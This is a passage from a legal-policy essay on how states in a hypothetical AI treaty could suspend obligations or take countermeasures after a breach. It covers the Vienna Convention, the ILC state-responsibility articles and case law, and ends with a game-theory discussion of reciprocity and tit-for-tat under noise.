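The commission's reasoning applies less easily to verification. B's prohibited run may give A a reason to train a larger model, but it gives A no obvious reason to hide that model from C. Gerald Fitzmaurice, who prepared the commission's drafts before Waldock, had proposed a rule that better fits this distinction. As Waldock describes it, if a state committed a fundamental breach of an interdependent obligation, the other parties could stop performing that obligation. They could treat the whole treaty as ended only after a general breach or something equivalent to repudiation. Under that rule, if B exceeded the cap, A could ordinarily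 exceed it too, but inspections would continue.

Article 60 as adopted is broader. Its test concerns the character of the treaty as a whole, and a treaty that meets this test can be suspended "in whole or in part". A could therefore suspend all its duties under the treaty, including those on inspections and incident notices, and C could then do the same.

If A could prove only that B failed to declare the site, B could reply that a data centre serving ordinary customers does not radically change anyone's position. Strictly, the test depends on the kind of treaty, not on how much harm this breach did, but a tribunal might well want to see some connection between the breach and such a change. A's claim to general suspension would be safer if A could also prove a prohibited training run. C could also argue that it needs inspections of A whatever B has done. That is a good policy argument, but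 I see little support for it in the wording.

A general suspension by A would also end its right to inspect B and C, and their right to inspect A. The treaty would still operate between B and C, so only C would have a legal right to demand entry to B's site. If C suspended the whole treaty too, no state would have that right. A and C would do better to agree to suspend only the cap, so that both could still send inspectors to B.

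### Suspending part of a treaty

Article 60 is unusual in letting a state choose which parts of a treaty to suspend. Under Article 44, a right to suspend normally applies only to the whole treaty. A drafter who overlooks this could give an AI treaty its own suspension clause without mentioning partial suspension, and a party that relies on that clause may then have to suspend inspections in order to suspend the cap.

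When a state relies on another ground, such as a fundamental change of circumstances, Article 44 allows it to suspend particular clauses and keep the rest in force if the ground relates solely to those clauses. The clauses must also be separable in practice, they must not have been an essential basis of the other parties' consent, and continuing with the rest must not be unjust. A cap and its inspections probably could not be separated under this test, because most parties would have accepted neither without the other.

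The parties can replace most of these default rules. Article 60(4) preserves any treaty provision that applies after a breach. In the International Law Commission's 1963 debate, Rosenne and the Soviet member Grigory Tunkin both insisted that a treaty's own rules on breach should prevail. Rosenne cited the International Labour Organization, whose constitution has an elaborate procedure for complaints about its labour conventions. An AI treaty could likewise require an expert finding before any suspension, or protect inspections by providing that they continue despite a breach.

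Some obligations continue during a suspension even if the treaty does not exempt them from it. Article 72 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the parties to refrain from acts that tend to obstruct the treaty's resumption. A suspending party could switch off the data feed from its chip-monitoring devices, but it should not destroy the devices or erase the records that returning inspectors would need.

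Whether A may train a model above a suspended cap is less clear, and Article 72 does not settle it. The suspension releases A from the cap, but A will still have the model when the suspension ends, and the other parties may refuse to return to a limit that A has already passed. A could make this less of a problem by keeping full records of the training run and offering to declare the model afterwards. Article 60 sets no time limit on a suspension, although Rosenne had asked how long one would last.

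Under Article 43, a suspension also leaves intact any duty a state has independently of the treaty. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held that Albania should have warned approaching ships about the mines in its waters. If an agent escaped from a laboratory in A and headed for hospital networks in C, C could argue that A had a similar duty to warn it, even if the treaty was suspended. No court appears to have applied that principle to an AI incident, so C would be unwise to depend on it.

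### Notice, objection and delay

Articles 65 to 68 set out the procedure for a suspension:

1. A notifies all the other parties in writing of the measure it proposes and its reasons.
2. The others have at least three months to object, "except in cases of special urgency".
3. If nobody objects, A sends the parties a formal instrument of suspension. Its head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs the instrument, or another representative who may have to prove their authority.
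4. If anyone objects, the parties seek a solution through the peaceful means in Article 33 of the UN Charter, such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration.
5. If they have found no solution 12 months after the objection, any of them can start a conciliation procedure through the UN Secretary-General. The conciliators can only make recommendations.

The International Law Commission intended this formality. It observed that governments had sometimes threatened to denounce treaties in public statements during moments of tension, and it insisted that such statements could not replace a formal act. A president could not legally suspend inspections just by announcing on social media that they were over.

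A can revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect. Some governments worried that this would make it hard for others to prepare, but the commission thought it more important to encourage states to change their minds. A could use this to bargain by giving notice, spending the next three months pressing B to open the site, and revoking the notice once inspectors were inside.

The waiting periods are long compared with a training run. In three months, B's site could perform about 4.5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 45% of the cap. B would almost certainly object, and after another 12 months the site's total could be more than twice the cap.

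A would therefore want to claim special urgency, which the convention does not define. Its case would be strong if B were close to completing a prohibited training run, and weak if the site had been idle for a year. Urgency only shortens the waiting period. A must still give notice, and if B objected, the two would still have to seek a peaceful solution.

The procedure can delay a determined government but probably cannot stop it. The commission concluded that states would not accept compulsory judgment by the International Court of Justice. If talks reached a deadlock, it expected each government to assess the situation and "act as good faith demands". Article 65(5) also lets a state that gave no notice give it later, in answer to a complaint. If A had already shut out B's inspectors, A could still cite B's breach when B protested.

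A dispute clause in the treaty would give B more protection. In 1971 India barred Pakistani aircraft from its airspace after hijackers took an Indian airliner to Lahore. Pakistan complained to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) under two aviation treaties. India replied that the treaties were no longer operating between the two countries and that the Council therefore had no power to hear the complaint.

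The International Court of Justice rejected India's argument in 1972. It held that a state cannot disable a jurisdiction clause merely by declaring the treaty suspended, because the clause may exist partly to let a court decide whether the suspension is valid. Otherwise any state could escape judgment by claiming that the treaty had lapsed. If an AI treaty gives a council or court the power to settle disputes, A would still be subject to that power after announcing a suspension.

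C might try to extend this reasoning to inspections, since inspectors also help establish whether an accusation is true. The argument is strongest where the treaty makes fact-finding by inspectors a step in settling disputes. It is much weaker for routine visits to A's data centres. The court's ruling also concerned only clauses on jurisdiction.

### Losing the right to suspend

A state can also lose its right to suspend a treaty by waiting too long. Under Article 45, it may no longer invoke a breach if, after learning the facts, it expressly agreed that the treaty remains in operation or accepted this by its conduct. Waldock was concerned about governments that keep following a treaty after a breach, then invoke that breach years later when they want to leave for some other reason.

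His draft was stricter than the final article. A state would have lost the right to suspend if it accepted benefits or enforced obligations under the treaty after learning of the breach. A could therefore have lost the right by requesting a challenge inspection of B's site, because that means enforcing an obligation. Article 45 requires acquiescence instead, so A can probably use the treaty to investigate without giving up its right to suspend. It should still state in writing that it reserves that right.

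Delay counts against A from the time it becomes aware of the facts. A would hardly be aware of a breach after a single satellite alarm that leaves the probability of a prohibited run at 46%, but it would be after an inspectors' report confirming that the site is full of AI chips.

### Which rules bind the United States

The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but never ratified it. China joined in 1997 and rejected the conciliation procedure in Article 66. The convention would therefore not apply as a treaty between them, but they would still be bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they accept them as legally binding.

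In 1963, members of the International Law Commission disagreed about how much of the law on breach was already established. Briggs said the only existing law in Waldock's article was the principle that a breach does not by itself end a treaty. He thought the rest came from writers' theories. Tunkin replied that the right to denounce a treaty after a material breach was well established.

The International Court of Justice largely settled the matter in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. South Africa had governed the territory under a League of Nations mandate, which the UN General Assembly ended in 1966 because of South Africa's violations. The court treated the mandate as a kind of treaty and upheld the termination. It considered that the Vienna Convention's rules on breach codified existing custom "in many respects". It also held that a right to terminate for breach exists even when a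 treaty does not mention it, except for humanitarian provisions that protect people.

It is less certain that the procedure in Articles 65 to 67 of the Vienna Convention is customary law. Hungary gave only six days' notice that it was terminating the Danube treaty. In its 1997 judgment, the International Court of Justice recorded that both parties agreed these articles at least generally reflect custom and contain principles based on good faith. Chatinakrob concludes from this and a later arbitration that Article 65 is customary law. But the court was recording the parties' agreement, which is weaker support than a ruling on a contested question.

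Robert Kolb, a law professor in Geneva, takes a narrower view in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). He describes a customary duty to consult the other parties, without the convention's stricter procedures. His view is the safer assumption for an agreement that includes the United States.

| Rule | Likely status as custom |
|---|---|
| Suspension for breach requires a material breach | Binding |
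| General suspension of interdependent treaties | Probably binding, but little tested in court |
| Humanitarian exception | Binding, though its scope is disputed |
| Notice and consultation | Binding in outline |
| Exact periods of three and 12 months | Probably not binding |
| Loss of the right through acquiescence | Binding as part of good faith |
| Duty not to obstruct resumption | Probably binding as part of good faith |

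If A were the United States and B were China, A could thus deny that it had to wait exactly three months, but it would struggle to defend a suspension without any notice. The two governments could avoid this dispute by writing notice periods into their agreement.

### Whether the humanitarian exception covers verification

Article 60(5) exempts some provisions from these rules. In a treaty "of a humanitarian character", a state may not use a breach to suspend provisions that protect "the human person", in particular those that prohibit reprisals against people whom the treaty protects. If AI inspections and incident notices fell within this exception, A could not suspend them in response to B's breach.

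Verdross had raised the underlying idea in 1963, citing the Red Cross conventions on prisoners of war, under which one state's mistreatment of prisoners does not free the others to do the same. Switzerland proposed the exception at the conference that adopted the convention. According to Chatinakrob, the Swiss delegate cited treaties on war victims, refugees, slavery, genocide and human rights in general as examples. A Tanzanian delegate worried that a state might be more willing to violate a humanitarian treaty if it knew the other parties would keep applying the treaty to its nationals. The conference accepted that risk to protect individuals who had no part in the breach.

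The argument for covering AI safety rests on the treaty's purpose. Chatinakrob notes that some disarmament treaties have mixed aims, and cites a commentator who regards such agreements as serving a humanitarian objective. The preamble of the 1997 mine-ban convention, for example, refers to the suffering and casualties mines cause among civilians. A treaty to prevent AI disasters could contain similar language. The argument is strongest for incident notices, because a prompt warning may let a hospital disconnect its network before patients come to harm.

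The case against starts from the wording, which requires both that the treaty have a humanitarian character and that the particular provision relate to the protection of the human person. An inspection of a data centre mainly reassures governments that their rivals are complying, and any benefit to individuals is indirect. The Swiss examples concern people whom a state might mistreat directly, such as prisoners and refugees.

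Another objection is that Article 60's drafters created general suspension with disarmament treaties in mind. If every limit on a dangerous technology counted as humanitarian protection because it might save lives, general suspension would apply to almost nothing.

The dispute over the mine-ban convention shows how governments may react to a suspension, but it is less useful for understanding the exception. On 17 July 2025 Ukraine notified the other parties that it was suspending the convention because Russia was using anti-personnel mines against it. Switzerland and a few other states objected. In December the assembly of the parties concluded that the convention does not permit suspension and called on Ukraine to continue to engage "as a State Party".

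Ukraine could not rely on a material breach, because Russia had never joined the convention. Kolb adds that Article 60(5) "would probably preclude" a suspension even if Russia had been a party. That supports applying the exception to a treaty with mixed aims. But the remark is brief and concerns a hypothetical case, and the mine ban prohibits a weapon that directly kills and maims people, so the remark offers a drafter little guidance on access to data centres.

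Russia is outside the convention, and a state could likewise stay outside an AI agreement. If a fourth state, D, never joined the agreement between A, B and C, they could not suspend it under Article 60 in response to D training a prohibited model. They would have to agree among themselves to suspend it, or argue that circumstances had fundamentally changed. Ukraine appears to have argued this, and Kolb thinks the argument possible but very uncertain. He notes that no international tribunal has accepted such a claim since the Vienna Convention took effect. Even a successful claim would not have allowed Ukraine to suspend its duties immediately and on its own authority.

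The humanitarian exception probably does not cover routine AI inspections. It might cover notices of incidents that threaten lives, if the treaty clearly presents the notices as a way of protecting people. Drafters who want either duty to continue after a breach should say so in the treaty rather than leave a tribunal to infer it.

Where the exception applies, a party cannot cite a breach as grounds for suspending its duties, but it may still be free to withdraw. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania lawfully withdrew from the mine-ban convention because they feared being at a disadvantage against Russia. Ukraine could not do the same because, under the convention, a withdrawal by a state in an armed conflict takes effect only when the conflict ends.

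## When countermeasures may reach verification and reporting

Unlike suspension, a countermeasure would let A refuse B's inspectors while insisting that B still owes A access. The law would excuse A's refusal only towards B and only temporarily.

The main rules on countermeasures are Articles 49 to 54 of the International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). They are not a treaty, but the UN General Assembly commended them to governments and courts often rely on them. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) counts 154 occasions up to January 2010 on which international courts, tribunals and other bodies referred to the articles or the commission's commentary. The United Nations' *Countermeasures* contains the commentary on these six articles and quotes the United States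 accepting that customary law requires countermeasures to be proportionate.

### How countermeasures differ from suspension

| | Suspension for breach | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| What B must have done | Committed a material breach | Committed any breach that injures A |
| What happens to the duty | Neither A nor B has to perform it towards the other | Both still owe it, but A has an excuse for not performing |
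| What A must be trying to achieve | Nothing in particular | B's return to compliance, or reparation from B |
| How long A must wait | Usually at least three months | No fixed period, but A must normally make a demand first |
| When it ends | When A chooses, since Article 60 sets no time limit | As soon as B has complied and made reparation |

The lower trigger matters most for small violations. If B sends an incident notice a few days late, A can rarely suspend anything, but it may take a modest countermeasure until B pays for any damage the delay caused. A may do this even after the breach has ended. Otherwise, according to the United Nations commentary, a state could end a violation, refuse all compensation and face no countermeasures. The commission thought it highly unlikely that a state could properly use countermeasures when the other state owed only an apology.

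If A's countermeasure is lawful, B has no right to take one in return, because A has not wronged B. Article 27 leaves open whether A must still compensate B for any material loss the countermeasure causes.

### Which states may take countermeasures

Only an injured state has a clear right to take countermeasures. Under Article 42, which the commission modelled closely on Article 60, A could qualify in any of three ways:

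- B owed the duty to A individually. This is always true in a treaty between two states. It can also be true in a larger treaty when a duty runs between two particular states, as when a host government must protect another country's embassy.
- The breach specially affects A. The commission's example is pollution of the high seas that reaches one country's beaches.
- The breach radically changes the position of every other party. A breach of the training cap probably would.

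The last of these applies only if the particular breach undermines everyone else's performance, since the commission observed in the United Nations materials that not every breach of a disarmament treaty does. As with general suspension, A would have a stronger case if it could prove a prohibited training run at the site.

A can improve its position by asking for access first. Suppose the treaty lets each party send its own inspectors to a suspected site. If B turns A's inspectors away, B has broken a duty it arguably owed to A individually, and A no longer has to show what was at the site. The argument is weaker if an agency sends the inspectors on behalf of all the parties.

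C's position is less certain when B hides an incident that harmed only A. Under Article 48, C can demand that B stop the violation and compensate A if the reporting duty protects a collective interest of the parties. But Article 54 leaves open whether C may also take countermeasures. It preserves C's right to take "lawful measures", a phrase the commission chose so that it would not have to decide the question.

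The commission had found some precedents. Western countries cut off landing rights for Polish and Soviet airlines after Poland imposed martial law in 1981, ignoring the notice procedures in their aviation treaties. In 1998 Britain banned Yugoslav flights over the Kosovo crisis without giving the 12 months' notice its treaty required, arguing that Milošević's government had forfeited its right to notice because of his human rights record. In other cases, governments that suspended treaties over similar abuses cited a fundamental change of circumstances rather than a right to countermeasures. The commission concluded that practice was sparse and that no such right was clearly recognised.

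That was the position in 2001. Many governments that Russia had not attacked froze its central bank's reserves in 2022, and some lawyers cite this as evidence that the law has since changed. C would still be safer using retorsion.

### Proving the breach and the purpose

A takes countermeasures at its own risk, because they are lawful only if B actually broke the treaty. An honest belief that it did is not enough. If A is wrong, its refusal to admit inspectors is an ordinary breach. A would owe B reparation, and B could then lawfully take countermeasures against A.

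This makes A's early evidence look weak. After a single alarm, the probability of a prohibited run is 46%, so if A relied on the run alone, it would more likely than not be breaking the treaty without an excuse. Two independent alarms would reduce that risk to about 7%. A could reduce the risk further by relying on B's failure to declare the site, once it can show that the building is a data centre.

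A state's countermeasures defence may also fail because the tribunal has no power to examine the other state's conduct. Mexico defended a tax that harmed American investors as a countermeasure against the United States. In *Corn Products International* (2008), the tribunal could not decide whether the United States had committed the earlier violation, because the United States was not a party to the case. It therefore rejected the defence. A should expect the same difficulty if a company brings the claim instead of B's government.

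Article 49 also requires A to act to bring B back into compliance, not to punish it. Another tribunal hearing a complaint about the Mexican tax examined the facts and found that Mexico had not enacted it to induce compliance. If a minister in A announced that B "must pay for its lies", B could cite the statement as evidence that A meant to punish it.

The Interim Accord case shows how a countermeasure defence can fail both on whether there was a breach to respond to and on whether the measure was meant to end it. In 1995 Greece promised not to object if its northern neighbour joined international organisations as "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia", the provisional name used at the United Nations. But in 2008 Greece objected to the country joining NATO, because the two had not agreed on its permanent name.

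According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 December 2011* (2011), Greece defended its objection in the alternative as a response to a material breach, as a countermeasure, or under the *exceptio non adimpleti contractus*, the doctrine that a party need not perform an agreement while the other side is failing to do so. Each defence required Greece to show that it was responding to an earlier breach of the accord by its neighbour.

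Greece's complaints included bad faith in negotiations, the content of school textbooks, and billboards showing an altered Greek flag. The court found only one violation, the army's use of a symbol that the accord had banned. In the separate opinion *Application of Interim Accord*, Judge Simma (2011) described this as a single, isolated instance and agreed that all three defences failed. The army had stopped using the symbol in 2004, so Greece's objection in 2008 could hardly have been meant to end its use. Greek officials had also said repeatedly that the dispute over the name was the "decisive criterion".

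The International Court of Justice (2011) found it unnecessary to decide whether the *exceptio* is part of international law. *Reactions to Non-Performance of Treaties in International Law* (2012) argues that the doctrine may still have an independent but limited role. Because the doctrine's status is unsettled, State A would be unwise to depend on it. Before acting, State A should record which breach it is responding to and what State B must do to end the response.

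### Demand, notice and urgent measures

Before A takes countermeasures, Article 52 requires it to call on B to comply, notify B of its decision to act and offer to negotiate. The request for clarification that A made after the first alarm may not count as a call to comply, because it asked about a building and did not claim that B had broken the treaty. A should say which duty B violated, what B must do now and what reparation A wants.

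The commission accepted that a state might give both notices at almost the same time, so A could act within days.

A may skip the notice and the offer of talks when it needs urgent measures to preserve its rights. The commission gave the example of a temporary freeze on assets, because a state may move its money out of foreign banks as soon as it expects retaliation. Refusing inspections would seldom qualify, since A can refuse B's inspectors next month as easily as today.

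A must stop its countermeasures once B has ended the violation and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both states. A proposal to arbitrate is not enough, because the arbitrators must already be in place. Under the United Nations commentary, political bodies such as the Security Council do not count either. An executive council of governments, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would probably be excluded for the same reason. A may resume its countermeasures if B refuses to take part in the proceedings in good faith.

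Under Article 53, A must end its countermeasures as soon as B has stopped the violation and made reparation. If B opens the site but refuses to pay for the damage it caused, A may continue, but it would then have a smaller grievance with which to justify the same measure.

### Proportionality

Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights involved. Those rights include the rights of the state in breach, and a tribunal may also consider the effect on other states.

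The Air Services arbitration of 1978 is the leading example. France and the United States had a 1946 agreement on civil flights. In 1960 they added rights for American airlines to fly from the west coast to Paris through London, and for French airlines to fly to Los Angeles through Montreal, according to the United Nations' *Case Concerning Air Service Agreement*. In 1978 the airline Pan Am planned to move its Paris passengers to a smaller aircraft in London. France objected that the agreement did not allow this, as IILJ's *Air Services Agreement Case* (2016) recounts.

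The tribunal held that an airline could change aircraft in a third country if the service was still continuous. France had therefore been wrong to stop Pan Am. The United States had responded by ordering Air France to stop flying to Los Angeles, which threatened to cost Air France more than Pan Am had lost.

The tribunal still accepted the American response. It thought comparing the airlines' losses was not enough, because the dispute also raised a question of principle for the United States' many aviation agreements with other countries. It admitted it could make only a "very approximative appreciation", and found that the response did not appear "clearly disproportionate". One of the three arbitrators, Paul Reuter, had serious doubts about that conclusion.

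Suppose B refuses one inspection and A then closes all 40 of its declared data centres to B's inspectors. A's response may be proportionate even though it closes far more sites, because the site B closed is the one in doubt and B's refusal challenges the principle that every party must accept inspections. The Air Services ruling would help A only to a limited extent, because the commission deliberately worded Article 51 more strictly than the tribunal's test. It feared that a rule against "clearly disproportionate" measures would give states too much freedom.

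A does not have to suspend the same kind of duty that B violated, and could suspend a trade commitment instead. In an earlier draft of the commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) warned that a strict like-for-like rule would reward a state for committing outrages that its victim was not prepared to copy. But it also thought that a response involving the same or a closely related duty was more likely to be proportionate. This makes inspections harder to protect, because if B refuses an inspection, A can more easily defend refusing one too.

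In the Danube case, Hungary broke its treaty with Czechoslovakia by abandoning its part of the dams, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river. The International Court of Justice held that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource and had continuing effects on the local ecology. A shared warning system for AI incidents is a common resource only in a looser sense, but if country A cut country B off from all warnings because B had filed one late declaration, B could argue that A was taking away a protection on which both countries depended.

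### Whether A can undo the measure

Article 49 requires a state to choose, as far as possible, countermeasures that let it resume performance later. Closing a data centre to inspectors satisfies this fairly well, since A can readmit them when B complies. A would do better still to leave its chip-monitoring devices running, store the data and hand it over when the dispute ends. B would then lose access temporarily but have no permanent gap in the record.

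Incident notices are harder to restore. The United Nations commentary uses notification as an example of a countermeasure that cannot be fully reversed, because notice of an activity has no value once the activity has taken place. The commentary says the duty to choose reversible countermeasures is not absolute, and it does not suggest that every withheld notice is unlawful. But a state with several lawful and effective options should pick one it can reverse. The commentary also warns that irreparable damage to the other state could amount to punishment.

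The content of the notice therefore matters. If A does not tell B about a planned training run, B loses a chance to ask questions beforehand, but inspectors may be able to examine the run afterwards. But if A fails to warn B that an agent has escaped and is heading for hospital networks, a notice sent after the dispute cannot repair the harm. A would struggle to justify withholding that warning when it could have barred B's inspectors instead.

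### What Article 50 puts out of reach

Some duties remain binding whatever B has done. A countermeasure may not affect:

- the duty not to threaten or use force
- duties to protect fundamental human rights
- humanitarian duties that prohibit reprisals
- other peremptory norms, which are rules so basic that states cannot agree to set them aside
- duties under a dispute-settlement procedure that applies between the two states
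- the inviolability of diplomatic and consular agents, premises, archives and documents.

A could not justify bombing B's data centre as a countermeasure. In 2007 an arbitral tribunal rejected Suriname's argument that its threat of force against Guyana was a lawful countermeasure. The military strikes that MIRI's draft allows as "Protective Actions" would need a different legal basis, such as self-defence.

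The rule on diplomats also gives inspectors some protection. The commission feared that governments would otherwise treat foreign diplomats as "resident hostages". The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the same personal inviolability as diplomats, and an AI treaty could do the same. If inspectors work for an international agency, their host owes the agency a duty to protect them. The agency has done nothing wrong, so mistreating its inspectors could never count as a countermeasure against B. A might therefore refuse to let B's inspectors in, but it could not detain those already there or search their papers.

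Article 50 does not mention verification or incident reporting. Anyone who wants to protect them from countermeasures has to bring them under one of the listed duties or rely on the treaty itself.

### Protection through human rights

A government that withholds an urgent warning puts people's lives at risk. In 1997 the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights distinguished between putting pressure on a country's leaders and inflicting suffering on its most vulnerable people. A countermeasure that exposes patients in B's hospitals to an escaped agent seems to inflict such suffering, since the patients had no part in hiding the data centre.

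This argument has a gap, because human rights treaties mainly bind a government towards people in its own territory or under its control, and courts disagree about how far the duties extend abroad. The patients are in B, in hospitals A does not control. A could reply that it owes the patients no duty under those treaties, although it may owe B a separate duty to warn, like the one Albania had in the Corfu Channel case.

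The humanitarian item is unlikely to offer more protection, because the commission modelled it on the exception in Article 60(5), which probably does not cover routine AI inspections. Human rights may thus protect a notice about an immediate danger to life, but they offer little protection for data centre visits or annual lists of chips.

### Protection through dispute settlement

Inspections are more likely to continue during countermeasures if the treaty makes them part of settling disputes. Suppose it requires a panel to send inspectors to both countries whenever one accuses the other of exceeding the cap. If B answers A's complaint by accusing A of the same thing, A must admit the panel's inspectors, even while taking countermeasures against B.

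The protection covers only procedures that relate to the dispute in question, including arguments about whether the countermeasure is lawful. It would not normally cover a scheduled visit to one of A's other data centres. A drafter could tie more inspections to the dispute procedure, but merely labelling every routine visit "dispute settlement" might not persuade a tribunal.

Incident hotlines are arguably exempt from countermeasures too. The last two items on the Article 50 list cover dispute procedures and diplomatic inviolability, and the commission explained that they help keep channels of communication open between the states in dispute. A hotline for AI incidents serves a similar purpose, since it could stop A from mistaking an accident for an attack. But the list does not exempt communication in general, so a tribunal would have to extend it to include a hotline.

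A direct challenge to the protection for dispute procedures has failed. In 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft. Qatar complained to the ICAO Council, the aviation body that had heard Pakistan's complaint against India. The four governments replied that the closures were countermeasures against Qatar's alleged support for terrorism and interference in their affairs, and that an aviation council had no power to judge such matters.

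The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in two judgments in July 2020. It held that a countermeasure defence does not by itself take an aviation dispute outside the Council's jurisdiction. The Council could examine the wider quarrel only as far as needed to decide the aviation dispute. The court did not rule on whether the closures were lawful countermeasures.

By the same reasoning, A could not avoid an AI treaty's dispute panel by claiming that it refused inspections in response to B's conduct in another field, such as trade. The panel's engineers might then have to assess a trade violation, which they have no expertise in. The judgments protect only the panel's power to hear the case, and do not require A to let inspectors back in while the panel deliberates.

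### Protection through a special treaty rule

The most reliable protection comes from the treaty itself. Article 55 gives priority to special rules that states have agreed on. The commission confirmed that if a treaty forbids suspending a duty under any circumstances, the parties may not suspend it as a countermeasure.

Governments have accepted such limits before. The European Union's treaties replace countermeasures between members with their own enforcement system. Members of the World Trade Organization must get authorisation from its Dispute Settlement Body before withdrawing trade benefits in response to a violation.

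According to the United Nations materials, a special rule in a treaty displaces the general law only if the two conflict or the parties have shown that they meant one to exclude the other; dealing with the same subject is not enough. The special rule therefore has to be clear. If an AI treaty provides only that its council "may consider" violations, A could argue that it keeps its right to take countermeasures alongside the council's role. A sentence forbidding any party to withhold incident notices because of another's breach would leave much less room for this argument.

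### Duties that A owes to C as well

When state A takes a countermeasure against state B for a breach, the countermeasure excuses A only for not performing duties it owes to B. If A owes incident notices to B, state C and an international agency, and stops sending them altogether, it violates its duty to C. B's breach is no defence to that violation, because C has done nothing wrong.

This problem does not arise in a treaty between two states, such as the nuclear arms treaty New START, under which the United States withheld data from Russia in 2023. In a treaty with more parties, the answer depends on whether A can separate what it owes B from what it owes the others.

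| A's duty | Can A withhold performance from B alone? |
|---|---|
| Admit inspectors sent by B | Yes, because C's inspectors can still visit |
| Admit inspectors from a joint agency | No, if A owes that access to all the parties |
| Send incident notices separately to each state | Yes in practice, but an urgent notice may be protected for other reasons |
| Send incident notices to an agency that informs everyone | Only if the agency may leave B out |
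| Put chip records in a shared database | Only if the database can block B's access |
| Avoid interfering with satellites | Sometimes: A might jam only B's satellites, but camouflage over a site hides it from C too |
| Stay below the training cap | No, because A also owes the cap to C |

As the last row shows, A cannot exceed the cap as a countermeasure merely because B has done so, though this may be its most tempting response, because it would break its promise to C. To exceed the cap lawfully, A would have to use general suspension under Article 60, which can release it from the cap towards every party. Even in a two-party treaty, a prohibited training run would be a poor countermeasure, because A would still have the model after B returned to compliance.

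The commission distinguished a third state's rights from its interests, so C cannot object merely because a countermeasure harms its interests. If A closes a transit route to B, businesses in C may lose money, but C has no legal complaint unless A had promised to keep the route open for it. Likewise, if A bars B's inspectors, C may lose information it relied on B to share, but A has broken no duty to C if C's own inspectors can still enter.

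Companies may also have rights under a treaty. The *Corn Products* tribunal held that the North American trade agreement gave investors their own rights, which Mexico could not set aside in response to a violation by the United States. If an AI treaty entitled hospital operators or cloud companies to receive warnings directly, A might face the same objection even if it withheld warnings only from businesses in B.

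A could avoid wronging C by getting its consent, since under Article 20 a state that validly agrees to an act cannot complain that the act wronged it. C might agree to a short pause in the agency's inspections of A if it also wanted to put pressure on B. It has much less reason to agree to a pause in incident notices, because its own hospitals would lose the warnings. If A instead keeps warning C but not B, C can pass each warning to B within minutes. B's hospitals would then be safer, but A would gain very little leverage.

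## Choosing a response: reciprocity and retaliation under uncertain evidence

A lawful response can still make matters worse. A has to work out which response would bring B back to compliance, and may have to choose before it knows what B is training at the hidden site.

During the Cold War debate over a nuclear test ban, governments were arguing about how to detect secret tests. The American strategist Fred Iklé thought they were neglecting what would happen after a test was detected. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it also fears consequences that outweigh its gains from cheating. He examined four kinds of consequence: the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and military measures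 that go further.

*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarises Iklé's 1961 article. Iklé expected little from world opinion because people soon forget. He also doubted that restoring the earlier situation would deter much cheating, because a cheat who escapes detection comes out ahead and one who is caught is no worse off than if the treaty had never existed. He described the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He concluded that the injured country must be visibly willing to go beyond restoration, even though this would mean higher defence spending and a greater risk of an arms race.

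### Two kinds of reciprocity

Reciprocity appeals to governments because it can sustain cooperation without a central enforcer. Keohane (1986), in *Reciprocity in international relations*, distinguished two kinds. Under specific reciprocity, particular partners exchange things of equal value, as when state A admits ten inspectors because state B admits ten. Under diffuse reciprocity, each state contributes to a group without closely tracking what it gets back, and expects the others to do the same over time. State A might warn state C about an escaped AI agent without expecting an equally valuable warning in return.

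Specific reciprocity protects A from a partner that takes and never gives, but it requires A and B to agree on who did what. If B believes it complied and A believes B cheated, A's response looks to B like an unprovoked breach, and B will retaliate. Diffuse reciprocity tolerates a missed contribution better, but a free rider can exploit it for longer.

### How one mistake can spread

Game theorists study this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate. Here cooperating means complying with the agreement. The usual payoffs for each round are:

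| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A cheats | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

In a single round, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and each gets 1. Repetition changes this because a player who cheats in one round may lose the other's cooperation in later ones. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, a strict form of specific reciprocity that complies in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. If both players use it and never make mistakes, they will comply forever and each earn 3 a round.

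Mistakes change the result drastically. *Include noise*, a page in the documentation for Axelrod, software that simulates these games, shows a short match between two tit-for-tat players. In the fourth round, one player cheats by accident. The other copies this in the fifth round while the first goes back to complying, and they then take turns cheating. In the eighth round, another accident makes both cheat. From then on, each keeps copying the other's cheating, and only another accident could end it.

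In the long run, two such players spend a quarter of their time both complying, a quarter both cheating and half taking turns cheating. Each player earns 3 a round when both comply, 1 when both cheat and an average of 2.5 when they take turns, so the overall average is 2.25. This long-run average is the same whether the players err once in ten moves or once in a thousand, because rarer mistakes only delay the decline.

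The standard remedy is to forgive some of the cheating. At these payoffs, a generous tit-for-tat player ignores one defection in three, chosen at random, which is the most it can forgive without making cheating profitable. If B cheats once and then complies, it earns 5 in the first round and, on average, 3 × 1/3 = 1 in the second. The total is 6, the same as for two rounds of compliance. If A forgave half of all defections, B would expect 6.5 and could profit by cheating every other round.

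Two players using generous tit-for-tat recover quickly from an accident, retaliating twice more on average before one of them forgives. If each errs in 1% of its moves, they earn about 2.97 a round instead of 2.25. Grim describes a 1992 model by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund in which strategies compete within a population and players make random errors. Generous tit-for-tat eventually prevailed over the plain version. Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, found that the most forgiving strategies do best under noise but also become easier to exploit.

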